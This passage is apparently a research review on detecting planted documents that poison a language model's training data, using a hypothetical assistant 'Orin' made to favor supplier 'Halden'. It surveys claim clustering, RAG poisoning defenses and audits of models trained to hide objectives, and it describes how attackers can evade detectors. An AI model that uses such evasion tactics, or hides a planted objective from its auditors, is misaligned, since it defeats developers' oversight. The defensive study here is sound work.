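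Scale may not be the main obstacle for a developer who can narrow the search. GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per short example on a 7-billion-parameter model, so checking the 2,000 documents that name Halden would take minutes, or somewhat longer if the documents are long. Ten percent of those documents are poisoned, the same fraction that Wu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues used in their main tests. But the poisoned answers in those tests all ended with the same words, while the documents about Orin have no common ending. It is unknown whether a news story and a forum post that teach the same preference would have gradients similar enough to form a cluster.

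## Can documents be grouped by what they claim instead of how they read?

A news story and a forum post can teach the same preference in quite different words, so a defender who compares the texts may never put them together. Claim extraction could solve this: a language model rewrites each document as short standalone statements, and the defender clusters those instead of the texts. The steps are:

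1. Select the documents that discuss AI systems.
2. Have a language model extract statements from each one, worded so that a reader can understand them without the document.
3. Rewrite every statement in a fixed form, with a subject, a behavior and a condition.
4. Turn the rewritten statements into vectors with a general-purpose text encoder.
5. Cluster the vectors. A group of statements with nearly the same meaning is a claim cluster.
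6. Have a language model describe each cluster in a sentence for a person to read.

Here is how three documents about Orin might come out of the third step:

| Document | Subject | Behavior | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post stating that Orin always recommends Halden | Orin | recommends Halden | always |
| Short story in which Orin gives two suppliers a line each and Halden a warm paragraph | Orin | favors Halden over its rivals | when a buyer compares suppliers |
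| Honest product review | Orin | answers billing questions correctly | when a customer asks |

The forum post and the short story have little in common as texts, but their rewritten claims nearly match. Rewriting should remove much of the variation in style and format, which would make the clean and poisoned groups more compact and so easier to separate. Nobody seems to have measured this effect.

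### The subject takes the place of the class label

Every claim extracted from pretraining text has a subject, so a defender can group the claims by subject to raise the fraction of poison within a group. Class labels serve this purpose in labeled datasets, but pretraining text has none.

Suppose that 20,000 of the million documents in the Orin corpus discuss how AI systems behave, including all 250 planted ones. Suppose also that these 20,000 yield 1,250 claims about Orin's preferences, one from each planted document and 1,000 from honest discussion of an earlier version of Orin. The last two columns show approximately how far apart the clean and poisoned means must be under the conditions from earlier sections, where σ is the spread of the clean examples in each set.

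| Set being examined | ε | ε(1−ε) | Distance needed, spectral signatures | Distance needed, k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 of 1,000,000 documents | 0.025% | 0.00025 | 63σ | 51σ |
| 250 of 20,000 documents about AI behavior | 1.25% | 0.012 | 8.9σ | 7.2σ |
| 250 of 1,250 claims about Orin's preferences | 20% | 0.16 | 2.2σ | 2.0σ |

For a given distance between the groups, the variance that the poison adds is proportional to ε(1−ε), where ε is the poisoned fraction of the documents. Selecting documents about AI multiplies this factor by about 50, and sorting them by subject multiplies it by another 13, for a combined increase of about 640 times. Two groups of short statements with different meanings could plausibly be 2σ apart, but not 63σ.

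The earlier approach of pulling out every document that names Halden only works if the developer already suspects Halden, and it misses 50 of the planted documents. Sorting by subject only requires the developer to know their own assistant's name.

An attacker can make this harder by writing about AI assistants in general, as the documents Tice and colleagues generated did. That subject would include far more clean claims, so ε might stay close to the 1.25% in the middle row.

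Too few clean claims are also a problem. The factor ε(1−ε) is largest when half of the claims are poisoned and falls to zero when all of them are. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models on 40,000 documents about an invented AI called PRISM-4. If a corpus contained those documents, every claim about PRISM-4 would be planted, so there would be no clean claims to separate them from. The defender would have to notice that the subject itself was odd.

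### What each step can lose

Selecting only 2% of documents, as in the example, is optimistic if the defender uses keywords. The blocklist that Tice and colleagues used flagged 9.30% of their pretraining data and 7.88% of their midtraining data. At 9.3%, the Orin developer would have 93,000 documents to process, and ε among them would be 0.27%. The developer would extract the same claims about Orin, but from almost five times as many documents.

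Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, studied which limitations of language models researchers write about. They started with nearly 250,000 papers and used a list of 90 keywords to cut these to 64,110. A language model then rated how much each abstract discussed such limitations and copied out the relevant passages, which left 14,648 papers. The team clustered the passages rather than the full abstracts, so their method is close to the first five steps of the pipeline. However, the clusters are broad topics, such as reasoning or hallucination, instead of specific claims.

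Annotators labelled 445 papers by hand to check the ratings. Their agreement with one another in the final round was 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so even people differ somewhat on what counts. All 445 papers had passed the keyword filter, so the check can't show what the keywords missed. A defender should also label a sample of the documents the filter rejects.

A language model that extracts claims from a document can leave one out, invent one, or remove context that affects a claim's meaning. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, devised a test for each error. They ran four extraction methods, including their own, Claimify, on 396 answers written by Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

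| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details covered | Claims that kept the context they needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 80.6% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 78.4% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 78.3% |

VeriScore almost never produces a claim that the text doesn't support, but it misses nearly half of the checkable details. DnD captures the most details, but about one in nine of its claims doesn't follow from the text. A defender looking for poison would probably prefer DnD's errors, because no later step can recover a claim that extraction missed. Unsupported claims rarely form a cluster unless the model keeps making the same mistake.

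Claimify and VeriScore extract claims for fact-checking, so they are meant to skip opinions and other statements that nobody could verify. Claimify also discards any sentence whose meaning it can't determine from the context. Either filter could discard poison. DnD and SAFE don't filter this way, and they extracted claims from nearly every sentence, verifiable or not. But all four methods work sentence by sentence, and no single sentence in the short story about Orin contains the comparison between suppliers. To find it, the defender would have to ask about the document as a whole, for example how the AI in it behaves.

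*AutoSchemaKG* (Bai, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to extract statements from pretraining text, including Wikipedia and a sample of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Some statements linked two named things, and others described events. A second language model estimated that the extracted links captured 90% of the facts connecting named things on Wikipedia and 85% on Common Crawl.

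The team also measured how much information survived by having Llama-3-8B answer multiple-choice questions about Common Crawl passages. It answered 97% correctly when given the full passage and 56% with no context. It got 77% with only the links between named things, and 95% with only the statements about events. This suggests that a defender should record what an AI did, not just which names appear together.

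Normalizing claims into a fixed form drops who made a claim, how confident they were, and whether the document is fiction. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast on electric vehicles in which a guest supports government regulations. Shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", the claim could seem false to a fact-checker who finds him opposing regulation of AI. Similarly, an honest review might report that Orin recommended Halden because the other suppliers were out of stock. If normalization drops that condition, the review will join the planted cluster.

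One way to test whether a short claim has lost context is to write the fullest possible version of it, look up evidence for both, and see whether the verdicts agree. A defender could adapt this test by checking whether both versions land in the same cluster.

Text encoders tend to give similar embeddings to statements about the same thing, even when the statements disagree. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric, 2025) grouped 428 million passages from about 4,000 news websites by the story they covered. Passages for and against the same thing ended up in the same cluster, so the team used a separate model to detect each passage's stance. "Orin favors Halden" and "Orin shows no preference for Halden" might likewise have similar embeddings. To measure this, the defender can label pairs of claims, including contradictory ones,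 as equivalent or not.

Hanley and colleagues used DP-means, a variant of k-means that starts a new cluster whenever a vector is too far from every existing cluster, so they didn't have to choose the number of clusters. It produced 146,212 story clusters. In the 30 clusters the team checked, 99.3% of the passages belonged in their assigned cluster. This check could not detect whether the method had split one story across several clusters, which could be the more serious error for a defender.

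They also dropped any cluster in which at least half of the passages came from one website, mainly to remove repeated headers and author biographies. A defender who copied this rule would throw away any poison an attacker had published on a single site.

A language model usually writes each cluster's description from a sample of the cluster. *A Structured Clustering Approach for Inducing Media Narratives* (2026) does this for news about immigration and gun control. A description can be accurate but too general to help. "AI assistants recommend products to customers" would fit the planted cluster, but it would give a reader no reason to look at Halden. Reviewers can compare a sample of descriptions with the claims in their clusters.

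### Clio: clustering summaries of conversations

The most thoroughly tested system of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use its assistant, Claude (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model first answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the user asked for. Clio then embeds these short answers, groups them with k-means, and has a model write a title and description for each cluster. When there are thousands of clusters, it also arranges them in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

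The team checked the steps by hand, using both ordinary conversations and ones that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged. They also tested the whole system on conversations they had generated themselves, so they knew the right answers.

| What was checked | Ordinary material | Flagged or harmful material |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that were accurate | 93% | 98% |
| Clusters with an accurate title | 99% | 96% |
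| Generated conversations placed in the right category | 94% | 84% |

On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there, though many of these errors were subtle. The summaries failed mostly on long conversations about several topics, where the model left some topics out. A summary could similarly miss a planted claim that takes up two sentences of a long article. Titles that failed on flagged material usually described the harm too generally.

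The 94% comes from 19,476 generated conversations in 20 broad categories, where random guessing would score 5%. With nearly a thousand conversations in each category, this was much easier than finding 250 documents in a million. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop for harmful material to Claude's evasiveness about it, which probably also lowered the quality of the generated conversations. A defender faces a similar risk, since a model that softens or refuses to summarize a disturbing document could hide the claim the defender needs.

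Clio has also found real groups of this kind. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the size of the cluster led staff to investigate, and they found a coordinated network and removed it. Tamkin and colleagues report that several of the abusive groups used formats that simple text matching would have missed. The keyword network resembles distributed poison, where each document is harmless alone and the effect comes from all of them together. However, Anthropic's staff could look up the accounts behind a cluster, while a defender with a web corpus often knows little more than the address of each page.

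Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove that a pattern is absent, and that it isn't useful for rare behaviors.

### A fixed list of concepts instead of a summary

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran each text through Llama 3.3 70B and used a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to break the model's activations down into tens of thousands of features. Each feature has a short label, such as "mentions of dogs", and a text's vector records which features it activated. This method doesn't require a model to write a summary of every text.

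The team tested whether this could reveal a small planted group by adding 10 generated texts to 990 ordinary ones. The added texts combined things that seldom go together, such as Croatian with many emojis, or the rules of baseball with slang. Looking for features that often occurred together despite having unrelated labels recovered these combinations. A language model given all 1,000 texts and asked to list unexpected correlations found the planted combinations only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

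The poison fraction in this test was 1%, close to the 1.25% among Orin's documents about AI behavior. But the planted combinations were deliberately strange, and there is nothing strange about Orin recommending a supplier.

The method also worked on real training data. Jiang and colleagues used it to search the post-training data of Tülu 3, an openly published language model, and found that mathematics prompts in a particular format were paired with answers containing the phrase "I hope it is correct". The trained model had learned this connection. Presumably nobody planted it as an attack, but a format that triggers a phrase works much like a backdoor.

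A fixed list of features can only reveal what is on the list, and it is unlikely to include a feature for an obscure company such as Halden. The company that released this autoencoder had also removed many features related to harmful content, which may be why about 4,000 of the 65,536 features have no label.

### Clustering evidence for fact-checking

*DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Truong and Tian, 2026) describes a fact-checking system that clusters the source documents for an article, with each cluster meant to cover one factual point. The system embeds whole documents rather than extracting claims, and its encoder reads only the first 256 tokens of each. It then merges groups of documents while the average distance between them is below a threshold. Truong and Tian chose the threshold by looking at examples and did not test whether the clusters match factual points.

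Truong and Tian's system came third of nine in a competition, mostly because its articles cited far more of the supplied sources than the baseline's did. They designed it to cite widely, partly by having it keep at least one sentence from every relevant source. They didn't test the system without clustering, so the result is not evidence that documents can be grouped by what they claim.

### Claim cards

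Other researchers have used extracted claims to defend against poisoned documents in retrieval-augmented generation, though not in training data. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up documents when a user asks a question and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. An attacker can plant documents for the system to find.

*Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing et al., 2026) prevents the model that writes the answer from seeing the documents. A separate model reads them and records each factual assertion on a claim card as an entity, a relation, an object and the source. This removes any persuasive wording, so a sentence saying that research has shown the herb coltsfoot supports sleep becomes "Coltsfoot, supports, sleep".

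An auditing component then scores each claim:

R = I × (1 − S)

S is the share of other sources' claims about the same entity that agree with a given claim, and I measures how much the answer changes when that claim is removed. The system rejects a claim if its score, R, is above 0.65. A claim with an influence of 0.9 and no support scores 0.9 and is rejected. If half of the other sources' claims agree with it, it scores 0.45 and passes.

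Across five sets of questions, this reduced the share of answers that endorsed the attacker's claim from 27.5% to 2.1%. In a separate comparison, removing the audit raised that share from 6% to 41%. The audit does much worse when an attacker plants several documents that support one another. In a test of such attacks, 70% got past the audit and 63% got through the whole system.

That weakness matters for training data, where an attacker normally plants many documents with the same message. Yu and colleagues treat agreement between sources as a sign that a claim is true, while a defender looking for poison would treat a cluster of agreeing documents as a possible attack. Claim cards help find the agreement, but the defender needs other information to judge whether it points to a true claim or an attack. The system also processes each document separately, so it can't extract a conclusion that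 follows only from several documents together.

### Finding a hidden objective with the training data

Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in 2025 that provides some evidence that searching training data helps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarizes the game. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in the reward model, which scores answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, then tried to find it with behavioral tests, tools for inspecting the network, and analysis of the training data.

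Several teams succeeded, and their success depended heavily on having samples of the training data. The one team without access to the data failed. Training data can therefore reveal information missing from a model's answers. Clustering was not necessarily responsible, because the summary doesn't separate what the teams gained from searching, clustering or reading the samples.

Inspired by Marks and colleagues' work, Sheshadri and colleagues trained models on documents that describe a behavior, such as flattering users or secretly favoring a country. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what behavior it was hiding. When the investigator could only use ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The most useful extra tool, which had the models continue many pieces of raw text, raised the success rate to 58%. With this tool, the rate for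 models trained on documents was 83% to 87%, depending on how they had been trained to hide the behavior.

A developer can therefore look for this kind of poison in the finished model as well as in the corpus. But they can question the model only after paying to train it, and a successful guess doesn't identify the documents responsible.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an end-to-end test of claim clustering as a defense for a pretraining corpus. *Cordon-MAS* and *TRIS* (2026) both protect systems that look documents up. *TRIS* clusters the retrieved documents and drops those outside the majority group, but it explicitly excludes poisoned training data from its scope. An end-to-end test would mix planted documents into ordinary web text, run all six steps, and count how many planted claims survived each one. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their training data,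 which could supply the planted documents, but the test would also need honest documents about the same AI.

### What would extraction cost?

Extraction accounts for most of the cost, because a language model has to read every selected document. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that Clio costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations of about 1,000 tokens each, including $45 for the summaries. The estimate uses 2024 prices for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, and assumes summaries of only 100 tokens.

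*Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) gives a much higher figure of about $200 per 1,000 scientific papers, using a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, about five times per paper. Checking the extracted statements against the papers added only about 1%, so a defender can afford to screen out invented claims. (This doesn't help with claims that the model missed.)

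The table applies both rates to the Orin corpus and to a corpus the size of Tice and colleagues' pretraining corpus, which is treated as 500 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. Scientific papers are much longer than 1,000 tokens, so the last column is an upper estimate.

| Documents to process | At Clio's rate | At the rate for scientific papers |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 about AI behavior | $10 | $4,000 |
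| 1 million, the whole Orin corpus | $490 | $200,000 |
| 46.5 million, the 9.3% that a keyword list might flag | $23,000 | $9.3 million |
| 500 million, the whole pretraining corpus | $244,000 | $100 million |

Bai and colleagues used about 78,400 GPU-hours to extract statements with an 8-billion-parameter model from 52.6 million chunks of text, which total at most about 54 billion tokens. Tice and colleagues trained each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models on ten times as much text in only about 20,000 GPU-hours. Extraction was so slow partly because Bai and colleagues made three passes over each chunk and had the model write long lists of statements, and a language model generates text much more slowly than it processes input.

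At that rate, processing all 550 billion tokens would take about 800,000 GPU-hours, or 40 times as long as training the model. The ratio is lower for larger models, because they take more compute to train while extraction takes the same amount. For a model with 100 times as many parameters, trained on the same text, extraction from the whole corpus would take about 40% as long as training. Extraction from only the 9.3% that mentions AI would take about 4% as long.

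## What distinguishes a planted claim from an ordinary one?

Claim extraction would leave a developer with thousands of clusters, nearly all of them made up of ordinary claims. Claims that are true and popular also form large, tight clusters. If Orin went offline for a day, thousands of people would post about it in nearly the same words, and that cluster would be bigger and tighter than the one about Halden. The developer therefore needs a decision rule that separates planted claims from ordinary ones.

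The best-tested decision rules come from retrieval-augmented generation, where attackers plant documents for a system to look up. Several defenses look for groups of documents that agree with one another. Some treat close agreement as a sign of an attack, others as a sign of truth.

### Close agreement as a warning sign

An attacker who wants a retrieval system to give a wrong answer usually plants several documents for the same question, so that they fill most of the places in the model's prompt. These documents tend to resemble one another more than honest documents on the same subject do. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, use this to search a whole collection before anyone asks a question:

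1. Turn every document into an embedding and link it to its ten most similar documents.
2. Calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the similarities across a sample of these links, and delete every link with a similarity below μ + 2.5σ.
3. Flag every clique, meaning a group of at least three documents that all have links to one another.

Without the second step, the method flagged 99.5% of the clean documents in Natural Questions, a collection of 2.68 million Wikipedia documents, because nearly every document has a few neighbors that resemble one another.

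Across six collections and nine attacks, CleanBase flagged about 1.9% of the clean documents on average. It missed less than 6% of the planted documents in seven of the attacks, and 16.5% and 34.2% in the other two. The attack with the highest miss rate tunes each document toward the question separately, so the documents resemble one another less. Jin and colleagues also tried two detectors that judge documents one at a time. One flagged 28% of the clean documents. The other flagged 0.4%, but missed 52% to 99% of the planted documents in the four attacks designed for retrieval systems.

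An attacker can evade CleanBase by planting only two documents per question, since two can't form a clique. An attacker who knows the detector's details can also make the documents less alike, and CleanBase missed 96% of them when this was tested. Both strategies also make attacks less likely to succeed. In a collection of financial documents, planting two documents instead of five lowered one attack's success rate from 42% to 29%, even with no defense in place. Making the documents less alike lowered another attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 90% to 60%.

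Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, wait until a user has asked a question. Their system fetches ten documents instead of the usual five, drops near-duplicates and clusters the rest. It then scores each cluster of three or more documents by multiplying its relevance, size and compactness:

S = cos(q, μ) × log(n + 1) × 1/d

Here cos(q, μ) is the similarity between the question and the cluster's center, n is the number of documents, and d is their average distance from the center. For example, five planted documents with a similarity of 0.9 and an average distance of 0.3 would score 5.4, while three honest documents with a similarity of 0.8 and an average distance of 0.5 would score 2.2. The system removes the cluster with the highest score.

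In tests with five planted documents per question, GuardRAG removed 87–100% of the planted documents and at most 10% of the clean ones. Against Llama-2-13B, this cut the success rate of the simplest attack from 77–87% to 2–8%.

However, the score has no minimum, so GuardRAG removes any cluster that is large enough, even when there has been no attack. Jiao and colleagues tested this by giving it clean documents that included several paraphrases of correct passages. It removed 36% of the documents, compared with 11% for ordinary clean documents, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. Five clean documents with the same relevance and spacing as the planted ones would also score 5.4. The team leaves how to tell malicious coordination from genuine agreement to future work.

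*SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds a second condition to protect honest clusters. The system flags documents that lie unusually close to the center of a k-means cluster, but removes them only if a language model also finds that their entities, purpose and relations differ too much from those in ten hand-picked clean documents. In a later stage, a language model checks the remaining documents against the question, one another and information from its training.

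On one set of questions, the full system cut attack success from 98% to 4%. The later stage seems to provide most of the protection. When Si and colleagues switched off one stage at a time, attack success rose from 8% to 25% without the clustering stage and to 56% without the later one. They don't report how many clean documents the system removed, so it is unclear how well the second condition protects clusters of clean documents.

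### Agreement as a sign of truth

*TRIS* does nearly the opposite. It fetches 50 documents, sorts them into three clusters with k-means, and keeps only the largest cluster. *Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) likewise raises its trust score when the retrieved documents agree, and lowers it when a document's embedding lies far from the others. Yu and colleagues' claim cards also count agreement in a claim's favor.

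Suppose six of ten retrieved documents closely agree on an answer. GuardRAG would probably remove those six, while a majority rule would keep them and drop the other four. The right choice depends on what share of the retrieved documents is planted. Five planted documents among 50 are a small minority, so the largest cluster probably contains ordinary documents. If the system retrieves only five or ten documents, the same five could be the majority.

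The results for *TRIS* fit this explanation. Attacks succeeded 3% to 4% of the time when the system fetched ten or more documents, but at least 85% of the time when it fetched only five. The paper attributes the failure to k-means, which is unreliable with so few documents. But the planted documents probably also filled most of the five places, leaving few legitimate ones to keep.

Even with 50 documents, the majority rule is a weak filter. In one test it discarded about 17 documents per question, but only about 2.5 of them were planted. It removed half of the planted documents and about a third of the honest ones. Used alone, it cut attack success from 67% to 33%. A separate check for documents that begin by repeating the question cut attack success to 4%.

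In tests with about 15 poisoned samples each, Giri and colleagues caught every document in which they had inserted an instruction to the model, but none in which they had only swapped a name or number. A document with one changed name still matches its neighbors on nearly everything else.

Each approach depends on an assumption about honest documents. CleanBase and GuardRAG work if honest documents vary more than planted ones, while a majority rule works if most documents are honest and agree. Neither assumption is safe for Orin. A fifth of the claims about Orin's preferences are planted, so a majority rule might discard the planted ones, but it would also discard every honest minority opinion. A rule that flags tight clusters would probably flag the posts about the outage first.

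### How a training corpus differs

GuardRAG measures relevance by comparing documents with a question. A training corpus has no such question, although grouping claims by subject partly makes up for this. Documents planted for retrieval often repeat the question they target, which makes them more alike. The documents about Orin lack this source of similarity, so rates measured on retrieval attacks are probably optimistic for training data.

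A false alarm also has wider consequences in training, because GuardRAG drops a document from only one answer, whereas removing it from the training data prevents the model from learning from it at all. CleanBase is a closer comparison because it deletes documents permanently. Jin and colleagues found that its false alarms did little damage, because other documents usually contained the same information. Even for questions written about documents that one of the detectors had wrongly flagged, the average similarity between the system's answers and the reference answers fell only from 0.834 to 0.828. A training corpus probably has similar redundancy for common facts, but less for obscure ones.

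### What else could a decision rule use?

A developer can also check whether a claim is more common than it should be by comparing its rate with that in a clean reference corpus, such as an older copy of the web or what people write about similar assistants. Suppose 20% of claims about Orin's preferences are that it favors one supplier, but only 0.2% of those about rival assistants are. A hundredfold difference is worth investigating, and once the developer has extracted claims from both sets, finding it only requires counting. But the rate would also rise if Orin really had started to favor Halden. A new subject has no earlier rate to compare with, and poison already in the reference corpus will make a planted claim look normal.

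Whether agreement among sources is a good or bad sign depends partly on whether the sources are independent. If three reviewers each have a 10% chance of making a particular mistake, the chance that all three make it independently is 0.1%. If the other two copy the first, the chance is 10%. Agreement is strong evidence of truth only when the sources reached it separately, and a campaign run by one attacker is a single source however many documents it contains. A developer can look for shared owners, shared authors and copied passages, but web text often lacks this information, and an attacker can spread documents over many sites. Honest news reports also copy one another, so copying alone doesn't show that a claim was planted.

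Planted documents may also appear within a short period. Checking for this takes little computation if the corpus records the date a crawler first found each page. That date is harder to fake than the one printed on the page. But product launches and outages cause similar bursts, and an attacker can avoid a burst by publishing slowly.

A developer can compare each cluster of claims about its own assistant with its written description of how the assistant should behave. If the developer wrote that Orin compares suppliers evenly, the planted cluster contradicts the description. This test requires no history and checks directly for unwanted behavior. The developer may want to remove even an honest cluster that fails, since Tice and colleagues found that a model trained without most discussion of AI made fewer misaligned choices. But criticism, fiction and safety research would fail the test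 too.

Detecting contradictions automatically is also difficult. Giri and colleagues found that their model gave contradiction scores of about 0.99 to both real contradictions and unrelated text. *TRIS* includes a more successful check, in which a language model compares each document with what it learned in training. When attackers reworded their documents, this check cut attack success from 32% to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%. But it was inconclusive on all ten questions about events after the model's training. A written description of Orin would have a similar gap for any behavior its authors didn't foresee.

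The most direct evidence comes from training two small models on part of the corpus, one with the cluster and one without it, and asking both about suppliers. Exclusionary reclassification applies a similar idea to image classifiers. Comparing the two models measures the documents' effect on a model rather than their appearance, but it requires at least one extra training run for each cluster. Souly and colleagues needed about the same number of poisoned documents at every model size they tested, which suggests that a small model can substitute for a large one when the backdoor is simple. A more complex behavior may not appear in a small model. The developer also has to ask the right questions, and can use the cluster's description to choose them, but the description may not reveal a trigger.

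### How many alarms would be false?

Even an accurate rule will produce mostly false alarms if planted clusters are rare. Suppose a corpus yields 100,000 claim clusters, of which 5 are planted. A rule that detects 90% of planted clusters will catch four or five of them. If it flags 1% of the other 99,995, it will also produce about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1 in 220 flagged clusters will be planted.

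CleanBase had the same problem with single documents. In one test on Natural Questions, Jin and colleagues planted 500 documents among 2.68 million clean ones. The method caught 452 of them, but its false-positive rate was 1.8%, so it also flagged about 48,000 clean documents, more than 100 for each planted one it caught.

A second test with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged clusters, would leave about four planted clusters and ten honest ones. But this estimate holds only if the two tests' errors are unrelated. Posts about an outage would be unusually common and all appear at once, so tests of rate and timing would both flag them. Source independence may be a better second test here, since people affected by an outage write about it separately.

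Looking at fewer clusters also helps. If 200 of the clusters concern Orin and all five planted ones are among them, the original rule will produce only about two false alarms. Even without narrowing the search, a person who spends five minutes on each cluster could review 1,000 in about two working weeks. A rule with these error rates is therefore usable for choosing which clusters to review, but not for deleting them automatically. The developer can run the quicker tests first and save the training test for the few clusters that are still suspicious.

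### Can removing a cluster make things worse?

What a model learns from a document can depend on the other documents in the training data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small language models on poisoned examples that shared a trigger, usually the name "Michael" in the user's request. They then repeated the training with a mix of these and clean examples that had the same task and format but no trigger.

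In one experiment, each request asked for the name of a bird. All the answers came from an 1838 book, but the poisoned ones were names that have since gone out of use, while the clean ones were names that people still use. After training on 600 poisoned examples alone, the model wrote like someone from the 19th century in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. When the team added 20,000 clean examples to the same 600, this rose to 71.9%. The model rarely wrote this way to people with other names.

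The team found the same pattern in three other experiments, including one with an image classifier. The table shows how often each model displayed the unwanted behavior when the trigger was present.

| Poisoned examples | Behavior measured | Poisoned examples only | Mixed with matching clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated bird names | Writing like a 19th-century person | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Number lists written by a model told to answer in German | Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
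| Answers that exploit a grading rule | Misaligned answers to other questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits with a white patch, labelled "7" | Calling other patched digits "7" | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the increase occurs because the clean examples provide a contrast. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the model can associate the behavior with either. The clean examples contain the task without the behavior, which leaves the trigger as the better explanation. Longer training doesn't explain the increase. In the number-list experiment, training on the poisoned examples alone for as many steps as were used for the largest mixture still produced no German.

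They illustrate this with a regression model that has two weights, t for the task and g for the trigger. Their result follows from choosing the weights that minimize

n_p(1 − t − g)² + (a + q·n_c)t² + c·g²

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The first term is small when the two weights together account for the behavior in the poisoned examples. The second term penalizes associating the behavior with the task, and the penalty grows as the developer adds clean examples. The value of q runs from 0 for unrelated clean examples to 1 for clean examples that match the poisoned task exactly. The constants a and c measure how hard it is to change the task weight and the name weight, respectively. The team assumes that a is much smaller than c because the task takes up far more of each example than a name does, so a small change in the task weight has a large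 effect.

An ordinary question from Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the strength of the behavior depends only on g. Solving for g gives

g = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

With the team's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone gives g = 0.03. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises g to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. The number-list experiment used the same numbers of poisoned and matching clean examples. The model answered in German 0% of the time when trained on the poisoned examples alone and 72% of the time when the matching clean examples were added.

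Clean data can also weaken the poison's effect. With the total held at 30,000 number lists, the share of German answers was 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and zero when all or none were. Replacing half of the clean lists with general instructions lowered this share from 33.6% to 28.4% in one version and to 10.4% in another. When the poisoned fraction was very low, adding more clean lists also reduced the effect.

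In the regression model, deleting poisoned examples always weakens the backdoor, and so does deleting the matching clean ones. Removal becomes risky when the developer deletes only part of a planted group and replaces it with honest text of the same kind. This could turn an all-poison set with little effect into a mixture with a strong effect. Deleting clean data that was diluting the poison can also strengthen the backdoor, as happened when spectral signatures removed the wrong images in a test by Hayase and colleagues.

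These results also mean that, in the training test, a small model trained only on a suspicious cluster might show no sign of a backdoor, even if the same documents would plant one when mixed with the rest of the corpus. Both training runs therefore need to include ordinary documents similar to those in the cluster.

Apart from the image classifier, Clarke and colleagues only fine-tuned two small language models, so it is unknown whether any of this happens in pretraining. The regression model also doesn't explain why one of the language models learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data. In the number-list experiment, the effect required a trigger, and it disappeared in all nine settings where the team removed the names. The planted documents about Orin have no trigger, so honest documents about Orin are more likely to dilute their effect than to strengthen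 it. A developer who mistakes the honest documents for a campaign and deletes them could leave less training data that contradicts the planted claim.

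## What happens when planted documents vary in style and topic?

A decision rule can judge a group only after clustering has found it, and an attacker can make that harder by writing every planted document differently. Even documents that all state the same claim outright can differ in four ways:

- wording, as in "Orin always recommends Halden" and "ask Orin for a supplier and you'll get Halden";
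- style or genre, such as a forum post, a short story or a product manual;
- surrounding topic, such as an article about restaurant kitchens and one about hospital beds, each with a sentence on Orin;
- how general the claim is, as in "Orin recommends Halden's pumps to farmers" and "Orin favors Halden".

Developers commonly remove near-duplicates from web text by measuring how many short runs of words two documents share. This catches an article copied to fifty websites. But the two sentences in the first item don't have even a two-word run in common, so the method would treat them as unrelated.

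The table shows how each kind of variation probably affects four ways of grouping documents. "Measured" means someone has tested a similar case, and "inferred" means the answer follows from how the method works.

| What varies | Near-duplicate removal | Embedding clusters | Activations or gradients of a trained model | Claim clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Fails (inferred) | Weakened (measured) | Often work if the poison shares a trigger (measured) | Should work (inferred) |
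| Style or genre | Fails (inferred) | Weakened if sources differ sharply (measured on clean text) | Unknown | Should work if the extractor can handle the genre (inferred) |
| Surrounding topic | Fails (inferred) | Fail (inferred) | Weak on insecure code (measured) | Should work (inferred) |
| Generality of the claim | Fails (inferred) | Unknown | Unknown | Split into smaller clusters (inferred) |

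The insecure-code entry refers to Improta's tests, in which the poison covered many programming tasks and several kinds of security flaw. Detection failed in those tests, but the poison also had no trigger, so the variety of tasks may not be the cause.

### Why document embeddings follow topic

A single sentence about Orin barely changes the embedding of a long article about restaurant kitchens. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) derives that if every document is a mixture of topics, then each topic has a center in the embedding space, and a document's embedding is a weighted average of those centers. Suppose one planted article is 95% about kitchens and 5% about AI assistants, and another is 95% about hospital beds and 5% about AI assistants. The topic they share gets only 5% of the weight in each average.

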